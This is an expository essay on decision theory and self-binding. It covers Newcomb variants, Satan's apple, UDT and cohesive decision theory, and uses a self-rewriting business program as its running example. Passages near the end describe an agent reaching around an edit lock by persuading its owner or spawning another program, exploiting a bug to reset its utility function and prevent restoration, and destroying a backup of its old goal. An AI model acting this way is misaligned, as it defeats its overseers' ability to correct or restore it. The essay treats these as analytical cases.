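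CDT recommends refusing, because paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. EDT recommends refusing too, since the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, and paying would be no evidence that it will get the $10,000. Now suppose the agent hears about the game a day in advance. If it is going to pay, it has an even chance of gaining $10,000 and an even chance of losing $100:

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

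If the agent is going to refuse, its expected gain is zero. Under both theories, it should therefore rewrite itself today so that it will pay tomorrow, and should spend up to $4,950 to do so. A theory on which the agent refuses after tails is thus reflectively inconsistent, because an artificial agent using it would replace it. If the predictor is equally accurate about agents that would pay and agents that would refuse, rewriting is worthwhile whenever its accuracy is above 50.5 per cent.

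The agent's goals and the rules are the same on both days. The agent changes its mind because it has seen the coin. This makes the case harder to accept than Newcomb's problem, because someone who pays after tails knows that they will get nothing for it, whereas a one-boxer usually leaves with a million dollars. The argument for rewriting requires only that the agent had good reason the day before to make sure that it would pay, not that paying is rational after tails. The argument therefore has to take another form if the coin landed before the agent existed.

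*Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (abramdemski, 2015) extends the same reasoning from coins to a bet on a distant digit of pi. Neither the agent, Sandy, nor the predictor can compute the digit when they make the bet. The odds favour Sandy. For example, if she wins $150 when the digit is even and loses $100 when it is odd, the bet has an expected value of $25 to her. The predictor can't enforce payment, and offers the bet only if it predicts that Sandy will pay when she loses.

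Sandy follows whichever plan was best before she had any evidence, so she would pay if the bet were on a coin. If the bet is on a digit of pi, she may not. Once she has a proof that the digit is odd, she can recalculate which plan was best, treating an even digit as logically impossible, and conclude that she shouldn't pay. The predictor foresees this and offers her no bet. Sandy would do better to rewrite herself so that she uses mathematical discoveries, like observations, to determine which part of her plan applies, but not to change the standard by which she picked the plan.

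abramdemski acknowledges that the argument is informal and doesn't specify Sandy's procedure well enough to be certain that she would refuse. He also assumes that an agent can make reasonable predictions about the results of modifying itself, and sets aside the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty that agents relying on formal proof have in establishing that a successor with the same proof system is trustworthy. The argument for the Monday edit needs a similar assumption. For a wrapper with one stored plan it is harmless, because anyone can read off what the successor will do. It is less obviously harmless when an agent replaces its whole decision procedure with something as general as Gloria's.

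### What the numbered steps take for granted

The five steps are compatible with Halperin's point that being rational doesn't by itself give an agent commitment power. They describe one way an agent could gain that power without a contract or anyone else to restrain it, and they show that an agent reasoning by CDT would want to use it. The remaining disagreement is about whether being able to edit one's code amounts to being able to bind oneself, and the steps assume a good deal on this point.

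The argument treats the code that the program writes on Monday (step 2) as the code that runs on Wednesday (step 1), but a program that can edit itself on Monday can presumably do so again on Tuesday night. Step 3 assumes that the predictor reads the code after the edit, which the program can't ensure if it learns about the boxes too late. Step 3 also assumes that the predictor has the code that will actually run, but many forecasters would have only the program's incentives or its description of itself.

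## The view that a good decision rule needs no commitment power

According to the argument for rewriting, the program has to do something on Monday if it is going to take one box on Wednesday. Some decision theorists think a better program could do nothing on Monday. On Wednesday, it would work out what it would have bound itself to do, and then do that. They can agree with Halperin that an agent may lack commitment power, but they think an agent with a good decision rule wouldn't be worse off for lacking it.

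### Satan's Apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes the main test case, which involves no predictor. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. She most wants to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as she can.

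In Meacham's numerical version, the first piece is half the apple and worth ½ to Eve, the second is a quarter and worth ¼, and so on. Losing the Garden is worth −10. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he offers every piece within two minutes.

Suppose Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will lose the Garden whether or not she takes the first. If she is going to take only finitely many others, she won't lose the Garden by taking the first as well. Either way, she gains ½ by taking the first piece. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after the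 first twenty.

Both CDT and EDT lead Eve to this result, and she can foresee it. Her total after *n* pieces is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises towards 1, but the total for the whole apple is −9. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her to someone with intransitive preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can therefore keep making trades they prefer and end up with a loss. Eve's preferences have no such obvious defect.

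Arntzenius and colleagues don't think this is a reason to give up CDT. If Eve can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. No number is best, because one more piece would always be better, but any large number will do. If she can't bind herself, planning to stop after a million won't help, because when she gets there she will be free to reconsider and will have a good reason to take the next piece. They conclude that an Eve without commitment power is rationally required to get herself thrown out of the Garden, and that agents like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

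To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles. Each cares only about Eve and advises her on one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should reason the same way. It is hard to blame any of them for the result. But the advisers are separate people who never had a chance to agree on anything, whereas Eve makes all her choices by one decision procedure, so the comparison won't reassure someone who thinks that procedure is at fault.

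Arntzenius and colleagues also consider an agent for whom an intention may be enough. Fred has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he never has a reason to depart from an intention to keep saying "1". Eve gains a little each time she breaks her plan, so she needs something stronger than an intention.

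Eve's ability to bind herself must also be extremely reliable. Suppose she binds herself to stop but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece. Over infinitely many offers, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises this defence as the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues don't state the principle themselves, but they confirmed to Meacham that they accept it. Halperin relies on a similar idea when he says that the causal agent who leaves with $1,000 reasoned well and merely lacked commitment power.

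The Binding Principle would excuse a lot, including CDT's behaviour in a problem called Death in Damascus. A man will die tomorrow if Death's appointment book names the city he is in. Death filled in the book weeks ago, based on a very reliable prediction. The man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and under CDT, whichever city he leans towards, the other looks safer. Meacham discusses a version in which the man starts halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from either, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He sets off towards one city, becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, and turns round. He keeps doing this until he has just enough time left to reach the nearer city. He wastes four hours in the desert, tired and thirsty, even though he can predict that he will. Since he could avoid this by binding himself to one direction, the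 principle implies that it does not count against CDT.

Meacham rejects the principle by analogy with a defense of CDT in the original problem. Some defenders of CDT suggest that the man should toss a coin to decide where to go. If Death can't predict the coin, the man has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Meacham calls this a mixed act, and replies that a man with an unpredictable coin is in a different and much better situation. Having the coin would help, as would being omniscient, but we don't ignore a theory's bad results just because an omniscient agent would avoid them. In the same way, telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself amounts to telling her that she would be fine in some other situation.

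This analogy doesn't settle the matter. Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's situation, so they can agree that it would be different if she could bind herself. Meacham accepts that if no rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then failing to avoid it is not a fault in any particular rule. His case therefore depends on finding a rule that could avoid Eve's bad result without binding.

### Meacham's rule

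The rule he offers tells the agent to perform the act that it would have bound itself to perform. It scores whole policies instead of single acts:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

CS stands for the agent's acting on a particular comprehensive strategy, or policy. Each *wᵢ* is a way the world might turn out, *iu(wᵢ)* is how much the agent initially valued it, and *ic(wᵢ : CS)* is how likely the agent initially thought it was, given that policy. "Given" can be read evidentially or causally, so the rule has an evidential and a causal version. The agent finds a policy with the highest score and performs the act it lists for the agent's present situation.

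Meacham calls the score cohesive expected utility and the rule cohesive decision theory. In a May 2009 draft, Meacham called them "committal".

For Eve, the policy of taking only the first *n* pieces scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and taking them all scores −9. No policy has the highest score, so Meacham allows any that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1. Stopping after 100 pieces scores within 10⁻³⁰ of that limit, so Eve may refuse the 101st piece when Satan offers it, even though she has never bound herself to anything.

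She may also accept it, because stopping after 200 pieces is good enough too. The same is true of every later piece. Meacham acknowledges that his rule permits her to stop but never requires it, so Eve could take the whole apple without breaking the rule at any step. A tie-breaker would fix this. If Eve always follows the acceptable policy with the fewest pieces, she will get the same answer each time, because her initial beliefs and values don't change. Without one, she still needs a plan she can be relied on to keep.

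Apart from this gap, the rule requires little of the agent. Meacham says it requires no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment. The agent can also use what it has learned, because a policy may prescribe different acts for different beliefs. New information determines which of these acts the policy prescribes, but it doesn't change how the policies score.

People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. He replies that anyone asking this already assumes the standard rule is right, since someone who accepts cohesive decision theory thinks that following it is the reasonable thing to do now. This answers the charge of incoherence but gives no positive reason to accept cohesive decision theory. To support the theory, Meacham relies on how well it handles cases like Eve's.

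He also accepts more than one meaning of "initial." He prefers the beliefs an agent ought to have had with no evidence, because the beliefs it happened to start with seem arbitrary. Another version of the rule uses the agent's current goals and its best current estimate of its initial beliefs, so an agent that has forgotten those beliefs can still apply it.

Another consequence of the rule casts more doubt on the claim that it needs no commitment power. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The policy of going and not drinking scores highest, so under the rule she should go. Meacham lists this among the rule's counterintuitive results.

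The rule goes wrong here because it scores each policy as though the agent will carry it out. That is harmless if the agent is sure to follow the rule at every later step. The alcoholic may not follow it, so she should stay at home unless she has a way to bind herself. A program that uses Meacham's rule needs no commitment power to take one box on Wednesday, but if it relies on its own later behaviour, it assumes that the same rule will still be running then.

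### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen, who thinks a rational agent would drink Kavka's toxin, has a different answer, which he calls resolute choice. Yudkowsky explains it with an example based on the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in choices between gambles. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. But they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400.

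Suppose an agent with both preferences plays a game in two stages. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. A switch then determines the prize at 12:05. Setting Y pays $2,400, and setting X gives a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. The switch starts at Y. Before noon the agent faces the second pair of gambles, so it prefers X and pays a penny to change the switch. If the game continues after the roll, the agent faces the first pair, so it prefers Y and pays another penny to change the switch back, having spent two cents to leave the switch where it started.

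A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it will change its mind and treats its later self as another player with different priorities. It might pay someone to lock the switch at X, as Ulysses had his crew tie him up. A resolute agent sets the switch to X before noon and leaves it there, although by 12:05 it would rather have Y. It does better because it doesn't need to pay for a lock.

Resolute choice also gives Eve firmer guidance than cohesive decision theory does. If she has planned to stop after a million pieces, she must stop. But she must have made the plan beforehand, and sticking to it when she would gain by dropping it takes commitment power. McClennen's view is best read as the claim that being rational includes this power, which Halperin and Arntzenius and colleagues deny.

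### Choosing on the spot

Yudkowsky agrees that being resolute is better than being sophisticated, but he thinks not needing resolve is better still. An agent could use an algorithm that gives the same answer whenever the agent consults it, so its earlier and later selves never disagree.

Yudkowsky points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts uncommitted agents as accurately as committed ones. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, an agent that takes one box on Wednesday without any preparation expects $990,000. An agent that binds itself on Monday expects the same amount minus the cost of binding, so if binding costs $5,000, it expects $5,000 less. Yudkowsky suggests that if an act at a given time always brings the same outcome, no matter when the agent decided on it, then an agent that pays to decide early shows that its decision theory is inconsistent over time.

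A causal theorist can answer that committing on Monday causes the million to be in the box, whereas deciding on Wednesday has no effect on whether it is there. Yudkowsky responds with Newcomb's Soda, in which an evidential agent would bind itself to vanilla before the trial but chooses chocolate when the ice cream is in front of it. That agent could likewise say that its decision gives different evidence at different times. Yudkowsky argues that if we reject this excuse because the payoffs are the same either way, we should reject the causal agent's excuse too.

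The comparison is awkward for anyone who accuses EDT of inconsistency but not CDT. A defender of CDT can reply that they accepted it because they think a choice should be judged by what it causes, not by the news it brings. Yudkowsky admits at this stage of his argument that he hasn't yet shown that only outcomes should count.

He also put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and one took both. All four settled on vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. CDT recommends two boxes and vanilla, and EDT recommends one box and chocolate, so neither theory supports the three who chose one box and vanilla. But either a causal or an evidential agent would bind itself to that combination beforehand. Four friends can't show much about how people choose, but their answers at least suggest that the combination comes naturally to some people.

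### Updateless decision theory

UDT, which Wei Dai proposed, has the same structure as Meacham's rule. Let π be a policy, *P* the agent's prior probabilities and *U* its utilities. UDT selects the policy π* with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w given π) · U(w)

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be. When the agent observes *o*, it performs π*(*o*), the act that the policy assigns to that observation. Like Meacham's agent, it uses the observation to find its place in the policy and not to score the policies again. That is why the theory is called updateless.

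The rules differ mainly in what "given" means. UDT scores a policy π by what the world would be like if the agent's program implemented π wherever anybody runs or predicts that program. A predictor's forecast therefore changes with the policy, even if the predictor made it long ago. The causal version of Meacham's rule counts only a policy's effects, so a forecast doesn't change with the policy if it was already fixed at the point from which the agent scores its policies.

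A variant of Newcomb's problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper shows what UDT asks of an agent. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, whatever the agent sees. With a 99 per cent predictor, the policy of always taking both is worth $11,000, and the policy of always taking only the first box is worth $990,000. (An agent might hope to take one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't. But either forecast would then come true, and Meacham has the predictor leave the box empty in that case.)

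UDT therefore takes only the first box. Usually the agent sees a million dollars in it and leaves behind another visible $1,000. One time in a hundred the predictor makes a mistake, and the agent takes an empty box and leaves the $1,000. The same reasoning leads UDT to pay in counterfactual mugging.

| Approach | What the agent needs beforehand | What it does at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
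| CDT with binding | An irrevocable commitment, made in time | Carries out the plan, with no choice left to make |
| Resolute choice | A plan | Keeps to the plan, even if it would now prefer something else |
| Meacham's rule | Nothing | Finds a policy that was best by its initial beliefs and goals, and does what it prescribes |
| Yudkowsky's timeless theory | Nothing | Chooses as though settling what its computation outputs everywhere, including in the predictor's model |
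| UDT | Nothing | Finds the policy that was best by its prior beliefs, counting its effect on forecasts, and does what it prescribes |

An agent that doesn't need to commit beforehand can still make mistakes. It must be able to work out the best policy in the moment, and it must follow the rule instead of comparing the acts in front of it. An agent that uses UDT is a different kind of agent from a causal agent, not a causal agent with a new ability. It has no use for commitment power in these cases because it never wants to depart from the policy.

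### When a rule recommends another rule

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the prediction would choose to become a one-boxer. Some people conclude that CDT must be wrong, because it recommends its own replacement. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the general issue in 1982. Choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, so one can apply a rule to that choice and see whether the rule recommends itself.

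Meacham makes the test precise by calling a rule self-recommending from a given point of view (a set of beliefs and values) if the policies its followers would actually carry out are among those the rule scores highest. He thinks a rule can reasonably fail this test when an agent expects to forget things, acquire different values or lapse from the rule. For example, an agent that has seen a coin land heads but will forget it before betting should wish that its future self would simply bet on heads, and the problem there is the agent's memory rather than its decision rule.

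Even without such cases, both standard theories sometimes fail. Eve would do better by CDT's own scoring if she took only the first 100 pieces than if she acted as a causal agent does. The agent with two transparent boxes would do better by EDT's own scoring if it always took one. If these agents could bind themselves, they would choose the better policies, and each theory would then recommend itself. Anyone who accepts the Binding Principle can therefore say that the failures don't matter.

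Cohesive decision theory does well on this test, though Meacham is cautious about saying so because he defined the test for rules that depend only on an agent's current beliefs, utilities and options. Its success isn't strong evidence that the rule is correct. The rule tells the agent to follow whichever policy scored best at the start, so that policy will also score best when judged from the start. Some bad rules could pass just as easily. For example, Yudkowsky's causal agent that values its way of reasoning above any sum of money would never replace its rule either.

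### Rewarded irrationality

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". The same reply applies to agents that rewrite their own code. If a predictor paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, most agents would have a good reason to make themselves believe it, but the belief would still be false. Likewise, an agent's desire to replace its decision procedure doesn't prove that the procedure was mistaken.

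This refutes the simplest version of the argument, which assumes that a correct rule would never recommend its own replacement. Yudkowsky accepts the point, and his Alphabetical Box is a similar example. He also accepts that doing worse than others isn't always a sign of irrationality. Suppose a gene causes both throat abscesses and a liking for gum, and chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't chew. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Someone with the gene who chews gum is much more likely to die than someone without it who doesn't, but she is still right to chew. She has no reason to wish for a different decision rule, though she may wish for different genes.

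Yudkowsky responds by restricting the argument to decision-determined problems, where an agent's payoff depends only on its choices. The predictor who pays for a false belief about Paris falls outside this class, because no choice of box would earn the money. So does a predictor that punishes everyone who uses a particular theory, whatever they choose. Newcomb's problem falls within it, because the predictor fills the boxes based only on which ones it expects the agent to take. An agent that takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet gets the million, just as a careful reasoner does. Yudkowsky adds that almost every problem in the literature is decision-determined, since a payoff table with a row for each act already assumes that agents who perform the same act are treated alike.

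This shows that the predictor does not penalize causal reasoning as such. Defenders of CDT can grant that and still object to the comparison. By Wednesday, a typical one-boxer is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a typical two-boxer between nothing and $1,000. The one-boxer ends up richer because she had better options, and each would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky's restriction rules out predictors that look at an agent's reasoning, but it still allows agents to face choices with different amounts of money available.

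Meacham finds Gibbard and Harper's reply unsatisfying for another reason. It shows that CDT is consistent, which nobody should have doubted, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a predictable reward makes an act rational. He thinks a better defence of CDT is to show that EDT has the same problem.

Arntzenius gives an example of this in a later paper. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. An EDT agent prefers to bet on the Red Sox either way, since it would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses $7 on average over the ten games. A causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time, and wins $7 on average.

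Both theories therefore leave their followers poorer in some cases, which weakens the argument from wealth for preferring EDT to CDT. This doesn't weaken the case for Meacham's rule in the same way, because agents who follow his rule take one box and also bet on the Yankees.

Inferring that CDT is wrong from the fact that a causal agent would rewrite itself requires the premise that, when payoffs depend only on choices, a correct rule never prescribes becoming an agent who chooses differently. One-boxers find this premise obvious, but two-boxers deny it because they think it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Both sides accept that a causal agent would rewrite itself, so that fact can't settle their disagreement. It also wouldn't show that UDT is right, since the successor a causal agent chooses need not be a UDT agent.

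### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill designed a case called Bomb as an objection to functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless theory. In a simplified version, you are the only person left in the universe and must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right sets off a harmless glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, put a real bomb in Left if it predicted that you would take Right, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take Left. The predictor made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The boxes are transparent, and you see a live bomb in Left. If you take that box, you will burn slowly to death.

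An agent with the policy of taking Right has to clean up every time. An agent with the policy of taking Left nearly always finds the box empty and has no cleaning to do, but once in 10²⁴ cases it finds a bomb and burns to death. Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as a few hours of cleaning. If the cleaning counts as 1 and the death as a billion, for example, the expected harm is 1 for taking Right and 10⁻¹⁵ for taking Left.

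UDT and functional decision theory therefore recommend taking Left, even though the agent can see the bomb. So does Meacham's rule, if the agent evaluates its policies from a point before the prediction. Schwarz calls the recommendation "insane". It violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. The agent with two transparent boxes also violates this principle when it leaves $1,000 behind, but it usually gets a million dollars.

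Supporters of taking Left can point out that agents with this policy hardly ever see a bomb, whereas agents who would take Right almost always do. Judged by how the people who follow them fare, Left is a much better policy than Right. But the critic is asking about one person who has already seen the bomb. That person doesn't benefit when others avoid the cleaning, and can survive by taking Right.

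A causal agent that could bind itself before the prediction, and that valued the outcomes the same way, would also bind itself to Left. In the rare case where the predictor made a mistake, it would also burn. Most people would call that terrible luck after a sensible gamble, because the agent could no longer do anything about it. The UDT agent isn't bound. It could take Right and knows that it would live if it did, but by its theory, doing so would be a mistake. Bomb is therefore most troubling for the view that an agent can do without commitment power, since the agent has to choose its own death freely.

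The proposal for a separate "commitment theory" would keep the policy without calling this choice rational. Decision theory can still recommend Right, but someone who has made the proposal's general commitment will take Left. They can admit that the act is irrational and that the predictor's mistake was bad luck, and still think they owe it to their earlier self. The proposal's author expects this to make such behaviour easier to understand, but doesn't think it avoids the harder philosophical questions in the end.

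Part of the dispute about Bomb may well be about terminology. Both sides can agree that the policy of taking Left was good to adopt and that taking Left now means death. But a program for this situation still has to return either "Left" or "Right", whatever its author calls the result.

The new name also brings back the need for commitment power. An agent that follows the right theory will take Left without any preparation if doing so is rational. But if taking Left is an irrational act that the agent has committed itself to, it must have made the commitment beforehand, and the commitment must still hold once the bomb is visible. A program that can still edit its code when it sees the bomb has a very strong reason to do so.

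## Whether an agent can undo its own rewrite

On Monday the business program rewrites itself to take one box. On Tuesday afternoon the predictor reads the new code and puts the million in the opaque box. That night the program can still edit its code. If it restores the old version, it will take both boxes on Wednesday and leave with $1,001,000. An agent that is free to rewrite itself today seems just as free to undo the rewrite tomorrow. If so, choosing a decision procedure doesn't bind the agent to follow it.

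Adding a line that forbids further edits doesn't obviously help, because the program could delete that line before restoring the rest of its earlier code.

This objection is flawed because it uses "the program" to refer to two different programs. The original program, which had a reason to rewrite itself, stopped running on Monday. Its successor is running on Tuesday night, so the successor's code determines any edit made then. The original comes back only if that code would restore it, which is true of some successors but not others.

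### Four successors on Tuesday night

Suppose the original program follows CDT and its only goal is money. The predictor is right 99 times in 100 and reads all of the code on Tuesday afternoon, including the parts that handle edits. On Tuesday night, the successor has a saved copy of the old version and is allowed to edit itself for free. It cannot see inside the opaque box.

The simplest rewrite stores an act. The program deletes its evaluator, the part that compares options, and leaves only an instruction to take the opaque box when the boxes appear. On Tuesday night the successor could load the saved copy, but it doesn't, because it has no code for comparing that option with leaving the copy alone. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes binding this way, as turning one's future self into "an automaton that is sure to one-box". The automaton is reliable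 because it ignores everything else. It would leave the transparent box behind even if someone put $2 million in it on Wednesday morning, and it can't do any business for its owner in the meantime.

A second rewrite installs a new decision rule, such as UDT. This successor does deliberate on Tuesday night and may well consider restoring CDT. But it evaluates whole policies, and under the policy "restore CDT once the predictor has finished," the agent takes both boxes on Wednesday. A predictor that reads the code will usually foresee this, so the policy is worth $11,000, compared with $990,000 for leaving the code alone and taking one box.

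A successor that runs EDT would also keep the new code, but for a different reason. It would treat restoring CDT as strong evidence that the predictor had foreseen the restoration and left the box empty. It loses this reason if it can look inside the box, because an EDT agent, unlike a UDT agent, takes both boxes once it sees the million.

Son of CDT is the successor that a CDT agent would choose to become. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, it takes one box if the predictor examined the successor. The predictor here does so on Tuesday, so Son of CDT has no more reason than UDT to restore the old code. But any new decision rule has to govern code edits as well as the choice of boxes. If UDT chose the boxes while an old CDT module controlled edits, the module would restore CDT on Tuesday night.

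A third rewrite keeps CDT and changes the goal. Suppose the successor counts taking the transparent box as a loss of $5,000. If it restores the old goal, the restored program will take that box and gain $1,000. That is a net loss of $4,000 by the successor's current goal, so the successor doesn't restore the old one. It would pay up to $4,000 to destroy the saved copy of the old goal if it were sure that someone else was about to load it.

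Everitt and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an agent learns to play chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its utility function so that every outcome has the highest possible value. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

The new goal must penalize taking the transparent box by more than the $1,000 inside. A successor that counted taking it as a loss of only $600 would still take it, for a net gain of $400. The successor must also judge the future by the goal it has now. If it instead judged the future by whatever goal it would have on Wednesday, it would restore the old goal, because it could then take the extra $1,000 without any penalty.

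The last rewrite is the plan-storing wrapper, which checks a memory for plans before it calls CDT. Its memory contains "boxes on Wednesday: take one" and nothing about Tuesday night. So on Tuesday night it calls CDT, which calculates that deleting the plan causes a gain of $1,000 and no loss. The program deletes the plan, and on Wednesday it takes both boxes. A predictor that has read the code will usually have left the opaque box empty. CDT can foresee this on Monday, so it no longer values storing the plan at $990,000, because that figure assumed the plan would still be there on Wednesday.

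| Rewrite on Monday | What the successor does about the old code on Tuesday night | Expected payoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Stored act, no evaluator | Never considers it | $990,000 |
| New decision rule (UDT) | Considers restoring it and declines, because that policy scores badly | $990,000 |
| Changed goal (a $5,000 penalty) | Considers restoring it and declines, because that would cost $4,000 by its new goal | $990,000 |
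| Stored plan, intact CDT evaluator | Deletes the plan to gain $1,000 | $11,000 |

All four successors can edit their code equally well, but only the last one, the wrapper, undoes the rewrite. This suggests that whether a rewrite binds an agent depends on what the new code leaves out, not on the agent's ability to edit it, though this is an inference from these cases and not a published result. The stored act leaves out deliberation, UDT leaves out the causal comparison that made the extra $1,000 decisive, and the changed goal leaves out the indifference to everything except money. The wrapper leaves out nothing relevant, so it does not bind the program.

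In the first three cases, rewriting itself achieves the original program's goal of getting the million dollars into its owner's account. This is true even if the agent has replaced itself rather than bound itself, as one might object. The objection has some merit, since a program with a new goal may not be the same agent in any interesting sense.

### Locking the evaluator out

A business program can't easily do without its evaluator for two days, so a lock that leaves the evaluator running would be useful. The wrapper needs only a small change:

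```
choose(situation):
    if situation is in plans:
        return plans[situation]
    otherwise:
        options = acts that leave this code and
                  its plans unchanged until Thursday
        return cdt(situation, options)
```

CDT still handles Tuesday's customers as well as before, but the list of options it receives no longer includes deleting the plan. The list doesn't include deleting the lock either, because that is also an edit. The program could therefore delete the lock first only if some part of its code could still choose to.

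The weakness of this design is that it leaves the evaluator unchanged. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, point out that an agent can modify itself indirectly, for example by influencing its operator or exploiting bugs. The evaluator might persuade the owner to load the saved copy, or start a second program that collects the transparent box. CDT values any such route at $1,000 minus its cost. The lock has to block every route in advance, because the evaluator needs only one. A successor with a new rule or goal is safer in this respect because it has no reason to look for a way round the lock.

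The owner may restore the old version without being persuaded, since on Tuesday night the owner also stands to gain $1,000 if it runs on Wednesday, and may have a backup. Even the automaton can't prevent its owner from replacing it. Everitt and colleagues analyze an agent changing its own goals, but not somebody else changing them back. Such cases matter a great deal in Newcomb's problem, because if the predictor expects the owner to restore the backup, it will leave the box empty, however well the program has bound itself.

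### Intending to drink the toxin

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays someone for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next day. The puzzle is a good test of the difference between intending to do something and being unable to back out.

Suppose a program enters the plan "drink" in its memory before midnight and keeps its CDT evaluator, with full permission to edit. After midnight the plan can bring no further benefit. Carrying it out would cause a day's illness, or the equivalent for a program, while deleting it has no downside. The evaluator will therefore delete it, and the program can work this out before midnight. So at midnight the program holds a plan that it expects to abandon. It is doubtful that such a plan counts as an intention, and a billionaire who could read the code would probably keep the money.

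A program that removed its evaluator until the following evening would drink the toxin. But Kavka's rules exclude hypnotists, and removing one's own ability to deliberate for a day looks much like self-hypnosis. The rules therefore forbid the simplest kind of rewrite that would work and leave the program with only an intention, which its evaluator can discard.

Gauthier and McClennen, who think a rational agent would drink, can be read as recommending the second kind of rewrite. Their agent still deliberates in the afternoon, but by a rule that gives weight to plans it did well to adopt. A causal agent can't acquire that rule just by intending to drink. It would have to change how it decides, and that change would have to last until the afternoon.

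### The cost of a lasting rewrite

If nobody can undo a rewrite, nobody can correct it either. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb problem, but a demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in that original problem. The demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the agent would take two boxes there, and leaves it empty if the agent would take one.

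Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since the agent's choice there doesn't affect what the demon puts in them. An agent committed to one-boxing in the original problem then gets $1,000, and an agent committed to two-boxing there gets $1,001,000. If an agent is equally likely to face either problem and the detection never fails, a permanent commitment to one-boxing in the original problem is worth $500,500 on average, and a permanent commitment to two-boxing there is worth $501,000.

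Schwarz uses the case to argue against the idea that people should bind themselves to one-boxing without knowing whether they will ever face Newcomb's problem. He sees no reason to think the original problem is more likely than the Revenge. A commenter on his post disagrees, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons who reward untrustworthiness are rare. Schwarz replies that ordinary people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cases of trust may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

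The commenter seems right that the two problems aren't equally common, but this only helps an agent that knows something about its surroundings. The business program learns on Monday exactly which problem it will face, so it can write a lock that expires on Thursday. The case for a permanent rewrite is much weaker, because it depends on which predictors the agent will meet and what they reward.

### Whether committing is a separate act

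Some people reject the idea that an agent first commits itself and may later undo the commitment. A good example is the argument in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation*, a post that presents Yudkowsky's model of blackmail. A baron has had an affair with a countess and threatens to reveal it, which would ruin them both, unless she pays him. In each pair below, the baron's payoff comes first.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
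|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the countess refuses, the baron loses 100 by carrying out his threat and gains nothing. A baron who is free to decide at that point will therefore keep silent, and a countess who knows this won't pay. But if he can commit to revealing the affair unless she pays, she will pay, because she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. Like the program's plan to take one box, his threat works only if he won't drop it when dropping it would be better for him.

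A reader asks what would stop the countess from having committed never to give in to blackmail. Another replies that whoever commits first wins. A third denies that there is any "first", because "your source code precommits you to certain actions". On this view, the countess's code already implies whether she will pay, without any separate event of "precommitting". She can only find out what her code implies and tell the baron.

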